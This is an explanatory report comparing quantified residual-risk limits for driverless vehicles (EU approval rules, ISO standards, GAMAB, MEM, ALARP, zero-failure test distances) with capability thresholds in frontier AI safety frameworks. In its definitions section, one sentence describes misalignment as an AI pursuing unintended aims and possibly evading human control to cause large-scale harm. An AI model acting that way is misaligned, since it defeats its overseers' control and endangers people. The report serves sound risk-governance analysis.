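# Quantified residual risk in automated driving and capability thresholds for frontier AI

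## What the two kinds of safety limit measure

An automated driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. A frontier AI model is one that performs a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced existing models. Such models power chatbots and software agents. Both technologies can contribute to people's deaths, and someone has to decide before releasing either one whether the danger is small enough.

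For driverless vehicles, manufacturers and authorities rely partly on a tolerated rate of harm, such as a number of deaths per hour of operation, and on evidence that the vehicle stays below it. Developers of frontier AI mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do that would require the developer to add stronger safeguards or halt. Because these thresholds measure capability rather than expected harm, a developer can know for certain that a model has crossed one and still have no estimate of how many people it will harm.

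### The vocabulary of risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from two standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning components. ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise without any component malfunctioning, such as when a vehicle follows a lorry too closely because its sensors cannot detect the ice on the lorry's roof. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) explains that both standards define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. They count only injury to people as harm, so damage to a car alone does not qualify. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk in the same two parts but counts more kinds of harm, including economic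 damage and events such as a successful cyberattack.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. An acceptance criterion is the highest level of residual risk at which a system counts as safe enough. A validation target is the amount of evidence the manufacturer needs to argue that the system meets the criterion.

The last two terms, acceptance criterion and validation target, are easy to confuse. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of automatic emergency braking, which can do harm by braking for no reason, so that the car behind runs into the vehicle. The acceptance criterion limits this danger by requiring that needless braking be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The validation target is the distance that test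 cars have to drive, with a pass/fail limit on needless braking along the way. Because the target concerns how much the testers know about the danger, a manufacturer who replaces road tests with another method needs a new target but keeps the old criterion.

How strict a criterion is also depends on which event it counts. Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 applies the term "acceptance criterion" sometimes to harm and sometimes to hazards or vehicle behaviour. Not every needless braking ends in a collision, so a limit on needless braking is stricter than the same numerical limit on collisions.

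A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself. In the template Koessler and colleagues offer for AI, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points because of that system. A numerical acceptance criterion for a vehicle is a risk threshold in this sense.

Most of the harms at issue for frontier AI come under misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person causes by using a model, as when a terrorist acquires a biological weapon with its help. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. In the extreme case, a system might evade human control and cause large-scale harm on its own. Vehicle engineers also use the term "misuse", but they usually mean that a driver or passenger handles the vehicle wrongly without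 intending to hurt anyone.

### Approving a driverless taxi

The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) require the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. The criteria apply to the residual risk within the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. The European Commission (2026) has since amended parts of the annex on compliance assessment.

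A footnote in the 2022 text suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation (one death in ten million hours) for the market introduction of such vehicles. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each run ten hours a day accumulates 3.65 million hours a year. At the suggested limit, the fleet would cause one death every 2.7 years on average. The chance of at least one death in the first year would be about 30%, treating deaths as independent events, so a fatal crash would not by itself show that the fleet exceeds the limit.

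According to European Commission guidance, the figure comes from aggregated EU accident data. The manufacturer combines the residual risks from scenarios in which a collision may still be unavoidable and compares the total with the threshold. The figure is only indicative. A manufacturer may instead use an injury rate, a collision rate or impact energy if it can show that the vehicle is no less safe than comparable transport in the same conditions.

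An average can hide high risk in a few situations. Betschinske and colleagues therefore distinguish macroscopic risk, the average risk that a technology imposes on society, from microscopic risk, the risk in a single traffic scene or scenario. The EU rules require the manufacturer to show that the system will not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The overall comparison is related to what engineers call a positive risk balance.

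A manufacturer that cannot satisfy the authority on these points gets no approval. After approval, the manufacturer stays responsible for the taxis' safety throughout the system's lifetime. It must notify the authorities without delay of any collision in which someone needs medical assistance, and show every year that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before approval. If the authority finds major failings in the manufacturer's safety management and the manufacturer does not address them immediately, the authority must withdraw the manufacturer's safety management certificate. It may then withdraw approval of the vehicle.

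Rules for driverless vehicles don't always set a numerical limit on risk. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers must provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, describes an approach built around a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The draft did not prescribe a single performance metric, but the safety case is still about the risk that remains in the finished vehicle.

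### Releasing a frontier model

The developer of a frontier model typically uses a safety framework it wrote itself to decide whether to release the model. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines capability thresholds as specific capabilities at which models may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". Its example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

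The developer tests whether the model has the ability in question. The result is a judgement about the model and isn't expressed per hour, per year or per number of users. Some frameworks do specify how bad an outcome would have to be. In OpenAI's framework, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it causes economic losses of several hundred billion dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company partial credit for this definition but objects that the capability thresholds aren't explicitly linked to it. Even with that link, the framework would need a maximum acceptable probability for harm of that size, because risk depends on probability as well as severity.

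Developers respond to a crossed threshold in different ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey of unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, describes some thresholds as tripwires. Meta's framework, for example, attaches outcomes such as "do not release" or "stop development" to its thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI use a series of rising thresholds, each of which requires a particular set of safety and security measures.

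Some rules set limits on quantities that are even less directly tied to harm. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Koessler and colleagues regard training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful mainly for deciding which models to examine more closely. Capabilities are a better proxy and are still easier to evaluate than risk itself.

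### Harm after safeguards, ability before them

| | Driverless taxi under EU approval rules | Frontier model under a developer's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the limit | Harm that remains after all safety measures | An ability of the model, considered without safeguards |
| Unit | Deaths per hour of operation, or another measure of harm | None |
| Period | Hours of operation, with duties over the system's lifetime | None |
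| Who sets it | The manufacturer, subject to the authority's assessment | The developer |
| If the system exceeds it | No approval; in service, corrective action or possible withdrawal | Stronger safeguards, or a halt to release or development |

An automated taxi fails if its residual risk is above the acceptance criterion. A capability threshold only determines which safeguards an AI model needs, so a model that crosses it may still be sold. The closest equivalent for cars would be a rule requiring stronger brakes on any vehicle that can exceed 200 km/h. Such a rule may be sensible, but no one could use it to calculate the expected number of deaths.

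Ziosi and colleagues contrast capability thresholds with the safety criteria of industries that combine severity and likelihood within a specific context of use. In US aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Each limit specifies a harmful event, a probability and a unit of exposure. They argue that capability thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk and capture mainly the possibility of harm.

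The aviation figure applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness reconstructs the reasoning. Aircraft systems were assumed to account for a tenth of accidents, which put the past rate of such accidents at four per ten million flight hours. The target for new aircraft was fewer than one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so dividing the target equally among them, as the European guidance document *AMJ 25.1309* describes, gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The total of 10⁻⁷ happens to match the EU's figure for driverless vehicles, but the aviation total counts accidents, any one of which can kill hundreds of people, while the vehicle figure counts deaths.

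Estimating risk from a capability also requires estimating how many people attempt the harm, how often they succeed, and how much damage each success does. A model can change more than one of these at once. In an example from Ziosi and colleagues, AI assistance reduces the skill and time that a ransomware attack requires, which can raise both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. Risk also depends on how a model is released. If two developers train equally capable models, and one restricts access to vetted laboratories while the other lets anyone download its model, both have crossed the same capability threshold, but their residual risks could be very different.

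Ziosi and colleagues conclude that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate when the criterion isn't directly tied to a concrete harm. An authority can tell a taxi company that its fatality rate is three times too high. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold learns that the model needs more protection, but not how much.

Frontier developers also consider the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for instance, have begun to use safety cases for particular risks. But many organisations report marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. That baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. If every developer compares its model with a competitor's latest, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing, whereas a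 fixed limit in deaths per hour stays the same as new systems are released.

### Choosing a number and showing that a system meets it

Giving frontier AI a limit like the taxi's raises two separate questions: can anyone set a number for the tolerated risk, and can anyone show that a system meets it?

Choosing a safety limit is largely a matter of values. Koessler and colleagues point to trade-offs such as how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safeguards should count. Showing that a system meets the limit is a matter of evidence, and doing one does not accomplish the other. A government could rule that no model may have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a thousand deaths, and developers might have no way to show that their models comply. Good accident statistics can establish how often human drivers kill people, but they cannot determine whether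 a driverless car should match the average driver or a much better one.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks safety limits for AI are hard both to choose and to support with evidence. Choosing them involves contested trade-offs that it thinks many parties should discuss together. Aviation regulators can draw on empirical data and well-understood ways of failing, whereas frontier AI lacks a comparable history and may fail in unprecedented ways. Driverless vehicles are somewhere in between. Records of human driving give manufacturers a starting point for choosing a number, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that for highly automated vehicles the usual calculation produces a validation target that no road-testing programme could feasibly reach.

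## How an acceptable level of risk is chosen for automated driving

In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry published rules for automated driving. One rule allows the state to license automated systems only if they can be expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission also called a positive balance of risks. The commission aimed to prevent harm completely in the long term, but accepted technically unavoidable risk as long as the balance stayed positive. Koopman and Widen (2024) report in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the German car industry in particular has since used positive risk balance as its guide to acceptable safety.

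Before automated driving, carmakers managed without a rule for choosing an acceptable level of risk. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) explains that the driver's own ability served as the reference for accepted risk, because a driver can overrule a driver-assistance system. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning components, doesn't state a tolerated level of risk. Engineers grade each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The grade determines which safety measures they must apply, but the standard doesn't quantify the risk that those measures remove. When a car has no human driver to fall back on, the manufacturer has to state what level of risk it considers acceptable.

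### Four rules and the numbers they give

ISO 21448 allows manufacturers to express an acceptance criterion in words or in numbers. Putze and colleagues note that it names four rules as valid grounds for numerical criteria. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) works out what such rules would mean for a self-driving car on German motorways. The paper assumes that the car's owner travels 4,000 km of motorway a year at an average of 100 km/h, or 40 hours, and that each fatal accident causes one death.

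GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good") is the rule that a new system may carry no more risk than an equivalent system already in use. For the motorway car, the equivalent is manual driving on the same roads. The calculation by Junietz and colleagues implies about 1.5 deaths per billion kilometres for manual driving, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Positive risk balance requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than human driving, so the limit for this car is below the same 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, though the rule doesn't specify how far below. Writers disagree about whether positive risk balance or GAMAB is stricter. Koopman and Widen count a vehicle that is no less safe than a human driver as having a positive risk balance, while *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines GAMAB as a requirement to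 exceed existing systems. The rules differ more clearly in what they use for comparison, since positive risk balance always refers to human drivers, whereas a manufacturer applying GAMAB can adopt the acceptance criteria of a comparable automated system once one is established.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) bases a limit on acceptable risk on the death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, about ten, rather than on driving data. According to EN 50126, a European railway safety standard, a single technical system may add at most one-twentieth of that rate to a person's risk of death, because people normally face risks from several such systems. With the mortality data that Junietz and colleagues used, the limit is 2.5 deaths per million people per year.

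The remaining rule, as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), sets two bounds. Risk above the upper bound is unacceptable, and nobody expects further effort below the lower one. Between them, the manufacturer has to keep reducing the risk for as long as the benefit justifies the cost. EN 50126 gives no values for the bounds, so Junietz and colleagues took theirs from an engineering consultancy. The upper bound is one death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk of dying on the road, and the lower bound is one per ten million, roughly the chance of being struck by lightning.

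| Rule | Basis of comparison | Deaths per person per year | Deaths per hour, at 40 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | Manual driving on the same motorways | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Positive risk balance | Human driving | Below 6 × 10⁻⁶ | Below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MEM | One-twentieth of the death rate at about age ten | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ALARP, upper bound | Risk of dying on the road | 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
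| ALARP, lower bound | Chance of being struck by lightning | 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

GAMAB and MEM agree to within a factor of three here, partly because of the assumed 40 hours a year in the car. MEM limits a person's risk per year, so a commuter who spends 400 hours a year in the car would need it to be ten times safer per hour, while the GAMAB figure would not change. ALARP's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of a thousand, and a car anywhere between them can still fail ALARP. For example, if a cheap extra sensor would prevent many deaths, a manufacturer that leaves it out violates ALARP even if the car is already safer than human drivers.

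### Different limits for riders, passers-by and society

The table applies one limit to everybody, but people tolerate far more risk from activities they choose. In the older studies that Junietz and colleagues drew on, the accepted annual risk of death is up to one in 100 for voluntary activities such as dangerous sports, about one in 100,000 for work, and one in a million for imposed risks. Junietz and colleagues suggest dividing such figures by four because mortality has fallen since.

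The proposed limit for riders is the sum of the GAMAB and MEM limits, 2.15 deaths per billion kilometres. This is higher than the risk of driving manually on the same motorway, but the extra risk is considered acceptable because riders benefit from the technology.

Passers-by get no direct benefit, and Junietz and colleagues expect them to object most to accidents of a new kind, such as those caused by software failures or cyberattacks. They therefore limit this new risk to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per person per year, summed over all the automated cars a person encounters. The more such cars there are, the safer each one has to be. If µ is the share of cars that are automated, the limit for each is

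6.25 × 10⁻¹¹ ÷ µ deaths per kilometre.

At a share of about 3%, this equals the riders' limit. At 30%, it is ten times stricter.

Junietz and colleagues judge the risk to society as a whole by total deaths. Fatal accidents on German motorways fluctuate around a long-term trend with a standard deviation of about 23 a year. Under their proposal, automated cars could raise the total by one standard deviation when first introduced, but the risk would have to be three standard deviations below the trend once every car is automated. The acceptance criterion therefore has to change as the number of automated cars grows, even if the car stays the same.

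### Deriving a limit from road statistics

Most of these rules need a figure for how often human drivers cause harm. In ISO 21448's example of automatic emergency braking, this figure is the total distance driven in a year divided by the number of accidents. Betschinske and colleagues describe how the standard deliberately makes the result strict. The engineer uses the upper estimate of distance and the lower estimate of accidents, which makes human drivers look as safe as the data allow, and can then apply a safety factor greater than one. A separate correction removes rear-end collisions that happened because a human driver braked for good reason.

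The same calculation works for deaths. Koopman and Widen cite official figures, published in 2022 and 2023, of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million miles in the United Kingdom. To convert these to an hourly rate, one has to assume an average speed. At 30 miles per hour, 74 million miles take about 2.5 million hours, so the American rate is 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The British rate is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Written as a formula,

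acceptance criterion = average speed ÷ (miles per death × safety factor).

With a safety factor of four, the American criterion is 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the indicative figure in the EU's 2022 approval rules. In the United Kingdom, a factor of 1.6 is enough to match it.

The hourly rate also depends on the assumed speed. At 60 miles per hour, the American rate would be 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, although the danger per mile is the same. A fixed hourly limit is stricter per mile for faster vehicles. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows one death per 300 million miles for a taxi averaging 30 miles per hour and one per 600 million miles for a car averaging 60.

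Accident statistics do not determine the safety factor. Koopman and Widen mention a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves that popularised the idea of deploying automated cars once they are 10% better than human drivers. They also cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. Applying these factors to the American fatality rate gives limits between 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Proving that a car meets a stricter limit takes more driving.

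Even a very strict hourly limit can allow deaths across a large fleet. *What is an acceptable risk?*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, raises this as an objection to all four rules. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 cars, each car uses its automated function for 1,000 hours over its lifetime, and the function just meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. The fleet then has about a 10% chance of causing at least one death. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it would be expected to cause ten.

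Fraunhofer instead proposes a criterion called "effectively no fleet incidents", which requires a critical event to be so improbable that nobody expects one during the product's lifetime. It counts violations of a vehicle's safety goals, weighted by severity, rather than injuries or deaths. The weights usually depend on expert judgement, and the method may be unusable where experts can't make a reasonable one. Two manufacturers of identical cars could also face different limits because one sells more of them, which is odd from a pedestrian's point of view, since either car poses the same danger.

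### Which human driver to compare with

The US average of one death per 74 million miles covers everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people driving old cars on icy country roads. A robotaxi is typically a new vehicle with modern safety equipment, and its operator may keep it on city streets in good weather. If it has fewer fatal crashes per mile than the national average, the reason could be the car or the streets rather than how well it drives.

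A fair comparison between automated cars and human drivers uses the same roads. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, the state's turnpike. The choice of road can therefore change the baseline by as much as the fourfold or fivefold improvement over human drivers that Liu and colleagues found might make automated cars tolerable to people. An automated car that only used the turnpike could have a lower death rate than the state average but a higher one than the human drivers around it.

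*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions comparing automated cars with unimpaired drivers only, or even aiming for no harm for which the automated car is at fault. Suppose that impaired drivers accounted for 30% of American road deaths and hardly any of the miles. Without them, the baseline would fall from 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Supporters of this baseline can say a machine deserves no credit for being safer than a drunk driver. But some people who would have driven home drunk will take a robotaxi instead, and a comparison with sober drivers leaves out the lives this saves.

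Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical automated fleet with 10% fewer deaths than comparable human drivers. The whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and the cars are more dangerous with the automated driver on than when a person drives them. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the braking system's benefit offsets the harm the automated driver adds. Something similar may already have happened with automation that a human has to supervise. Goodall estimated that early adopters of one such feature had 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment, though the cars were still said to be much safer than the US fleet as a whole.

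The right baseline depends on the question. Predicting whether road deaths will fall requires comparing robotaxis with the trips they replace, including those by drunk drivers and in old cars. A competent person driving the same car on the same streets is the right comparison for judging whether the software drives well. Koopman and Widen think that a fair baseline of this kind is achievable but needs detailed data on how human drivers cause harm in many combinations of circumstances.

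All of these comparisons are per mile. Koopman, an engineer, argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that deaths per head of population are ultimately a better measure, because cheap robotaxi rides may lead people to travel more or give up safer public transport. If automated cars were 10% safer per mile but people travelled 20% further by car, deaths would rise by 8%.

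### The law in late 2026

European law compares automated vehicles with carefully driven manual ones. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) examines the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, and UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems that hand control back to a driver when necessary. Both regulations define unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for people in the vehicle and other road users, that is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Neither defines risk or safety itself.

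Accident statistics don't list careful drivers separately, so regulators need a model of one. Japan proposed the model in Regulation 157. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) describes how it divides accidents into those a competent and careful driver could reasonably foresee and prevent, and those they could not. Nolte and colleagues point out that, under the regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent only some of the collisions that a competent human could not. The regulation therefore allows some risk to remain.

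The EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is based on accident data that include careless and drunk drivers. Meeting the limit therefore does not show that a vehicle drives as safely as a careful person.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which amends the EU rules, is already in force. So far, a small-series scheme has limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year across the EU. According to recitals reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, it is now appropriate to lift this cap, starting with cars that park themselves.

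*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the rules the UN vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 take effect in January 2027. They consist of a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the global technical regulation together, and China is now writing its own more detailed mandatory standards based on it. The drafts relied on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service, according to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

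The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same comparison as the EU. The government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The law there also requires the absence of unreasonable risk, but in practice regulators enforce this mainly through recalls, when they can identify a particular defect.

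### A better average can hide an unreasonable risk

ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". A positive risk balance, meaning less harm on average than human driving causes, is not enough on its own to show that risk is acceptable in this sense. Industry documents have been vague about how the two criteria relate. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 white paper by carmakers and suppliers, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but seems to adopt positive risk balance as its objective. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the relationship between the two criteria needs clarifying.

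The comparison with human drivers can be one test among several. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. The overall goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, which the paper divides into acceptance criteria for different kinds of hazard. Some criteria concern totals, such as the number of collisions over many miles, while others allow engineers to judge a single event. The criteria must cover both the conflicts an automated car starts and those in which it responds to someone else's surprising behaviour, partly because automated cars may create dangers that human drivers don't. On this view, a positive risk balance compared with human drivers can support a claim that no unreasonable risk remains, but can't establish it alone.

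Koopman gives the example of robotaxis that protect their passengers perfectly but triple the number of pedestrians killed. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and 7,522 of those killed in 2022 were pedestrians. If robotaxis replaced all other cars and only pedestrians died, the total would be about 22,600, a fall of more than 40%. The fleet would easily have a positive risk balance, but about 15,000 more pedestrians would die every year, many of them people who couldn't afford to ride in a robotaxi.

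Such a fleet could fail the EU requirement not to increase risk in any safety-relevant scenario, if the manufacturer tests the right scenarios. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission, cited by Koopman and Widen, goes further and recommends that no category of road user face more harm than before, even if total harm falls.

Koopman also gives an example of the opposite failure, in which every automated car in a city drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars have no specific defect that a regulator could order a manufacturer to fix, but the roads become more dangerous because most drivers today are older and safer. Koopman concludes that the absence of unreasonable risk doesn't guarantee a positive risk balance. This is a fair criticism of a system that relies on recalls, but it applies less to the European definition, under which a fleet more dangerous than a careful driver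 already poses an unreasonable risk.

Koopman proposes several minimum requirements with no trade-offs between them, so a very low death rate could not make up for running red lights. Automated vehicles would have to be at least as safe on average as comparable human-driven ones. They would also have to avoid a substantive increase in risk for any identifiable group, obey traffic law unless there is a good reason not to, and have no unresolved defects of the kind that would lead to a recall.

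Supporters of the industry answer that critics like Koopman expect perfection while lives are being saved. In the pedestrian example, keeping the robotaxis off the road would mean about 15,000 fewer pedestrian deaths but more than 32,000 additional deaths among other people. A ban on extra risk to any group must also define "group" carefully. If investigators divide victims by age, location, means of transport and time of day, they will find some group that fared worse by chance alone. Koopman's word "substantive" allows for a threshold, which someone still has to choose.

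Another reply is that the risk may fall with time. Junietz and colleagues note that each new generation of airliners initially had a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already in service, but had the lowest rate of all within five to ten years. They think automated cars may follow a similar course, and warn that delaying them could lead to many avoidable deaths. Koopman and Widen object that releasing the cars early exposes today's road users to extra danger for the sake of future ones, who may never benefit if the technology fails to improve as promised. They cite a death during a test of an automated car in 2018, which came far sooner than the death rate of human drivers would have suggested. Junietz and colleagues would limit the danger by restricting the number of cars sold at first and monitoring every accident and near miss. Koopman sees no reason to hold back a vehicle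 that meets all the minimum requirements, even if it isn't perfect.

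## How much failure-free driving would prove a target

A manufacturer that adopts the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour still has to show that its cars meet it. The most direct evidence is a long period of driving without a death, and basic statistics determine how long it must be.

### The zero-event bound

The usual calculation treats deaths as a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently of one another, one at a time, at a constant average rate. If the rate is R deaths per hour, the chance of no deaths in T hours is e^(−RT). A car exactly at the EU limit would get through ten million hours without a death 37% of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence. Over 30 million hours, the chance falls to 5%. In general, showing with confidence α that the rate is below R takes

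T = −ln(1 − α) ÷ R

hours without a death. At 95% confidence, this is about 3 ÷ R. ISO 21448 contains the same formula, which Betschinske and colleagues use to derive a test distance for automatic emergency braking. Nothing in it is specific to cars, and it applies equally to a rare failure of an AI model.

Proving that a system meets the EU limit would take about 30 million hours of failure-free driving, or 1.5 billion km at an average of 50 km/h. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each run ten hours a day would need a little over eight years.

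Here, 95% confidence means that a car worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that this is very different from a 95% probability that the car meets the limit, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

The test also fails many cars that are safe enough. A car exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing. The German engineers Wachenfeld and Winner calculated that a car must be about 4.3 times safer than the limit to have a 50% chance of passing, and 28 times safer to have a 90% chance.

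### When someone dies during the test

A single death in the 30 million hours means that the car fails. To tolerate a death, the tester has to plan a longer test from the start. These are the requirements for the EU limit at 95% confidence:

| Deaths allowed | Hours of driving | Distance at 50 km/h | Chance that a car twice as safe as the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 1.5 billion km | 22% |
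| 1 | 47 million | 2.4 billion km | 31% |
| 2 | 63 million | 3.1 billion km | 39% |
| 5 | 105 million | 5.3 billion km | 57% |
| 10 | 170 million | 8.5 billion km | 77% |

The manufacturer must choose a row, and so how many deaths to allow, before the driving begins. Suppose it plans for no deaths, has one, and carries on to 47 million hours as if it had planned to allow one. A car exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the manufacturer has to modify the system and start again from zero.

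### Estimates for American roads and German motorways

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for US roads in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their benchmark was the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025.

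Proving that automated cars are better than human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the benchmark would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing a statistically significant improvement, and 11 billion miles for an 80% chance. The 100 cars would need some 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99, and chance alone can easily move either total by ten. If the improvement were only 5%, an 80% chance of showing it would take 215 billion miles. Even estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires about 96 deaths.

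Targets for more common events take much less driving to prove. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that automated vehicles match that rate, and the imaginary fleet could cover that distance in a month. Showing a crash rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would still take 65 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock assume that the car's death rate stays constant and that the human rate is known exactly. They call their results optimistic because of the second assumption. The human rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so the benchmark would be outdated by the end of a test lasting decades. According to one study they cite, 25% of injuries and 60% of minor crashes also go unreported.

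Wachenfeld and Winner started from German data for 2012, when there was one fatal accident per 210 million km on all roads and one per 662 million km on motorways. They assumed an automated car twice as safe as human drivers and calculated how far it must drive to have an even chance of passing a test at the 5% error level. It must drive about ten times the average distance between fatal accidents in the 2012 data, or 6.62 billion km if it drives itself only on motorways. About five fatal accidents could happen over that distance. Mercedes drove 36 million km, less than a hundredth as far, before it released one generation of its E-Class.

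The German motorway figure is about 15 times the American one of 275 million miles (443 million km), but the two don't conflict. German motorways had about 4.5 times as many kilometres per fatal accident as American roads had per death, and Wachenfeld and Winner's test is about 3.3 times as long relative to its benchmark because it gives a good car a reasonable chance of passing. Their result means that manufacturers need a longer test on easier roads, because human drivers set a higher standard there. This makes it very hard to prove that automated driving is safe on motorways, which are a natural place to introduce it.

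### Older results on ultra-reliable software

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, with stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a NASA-style requirement that a flight system must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, and these systems are so expensive that they can rarely afford more than ten copies.

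Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. One is a reliability growth model, which predicts how reliable a program will become from how its failure rate falls during debugging. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, removing six bugs from a program cut its chance of failing on a given input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because it would almost never cause a failure that revealed it.

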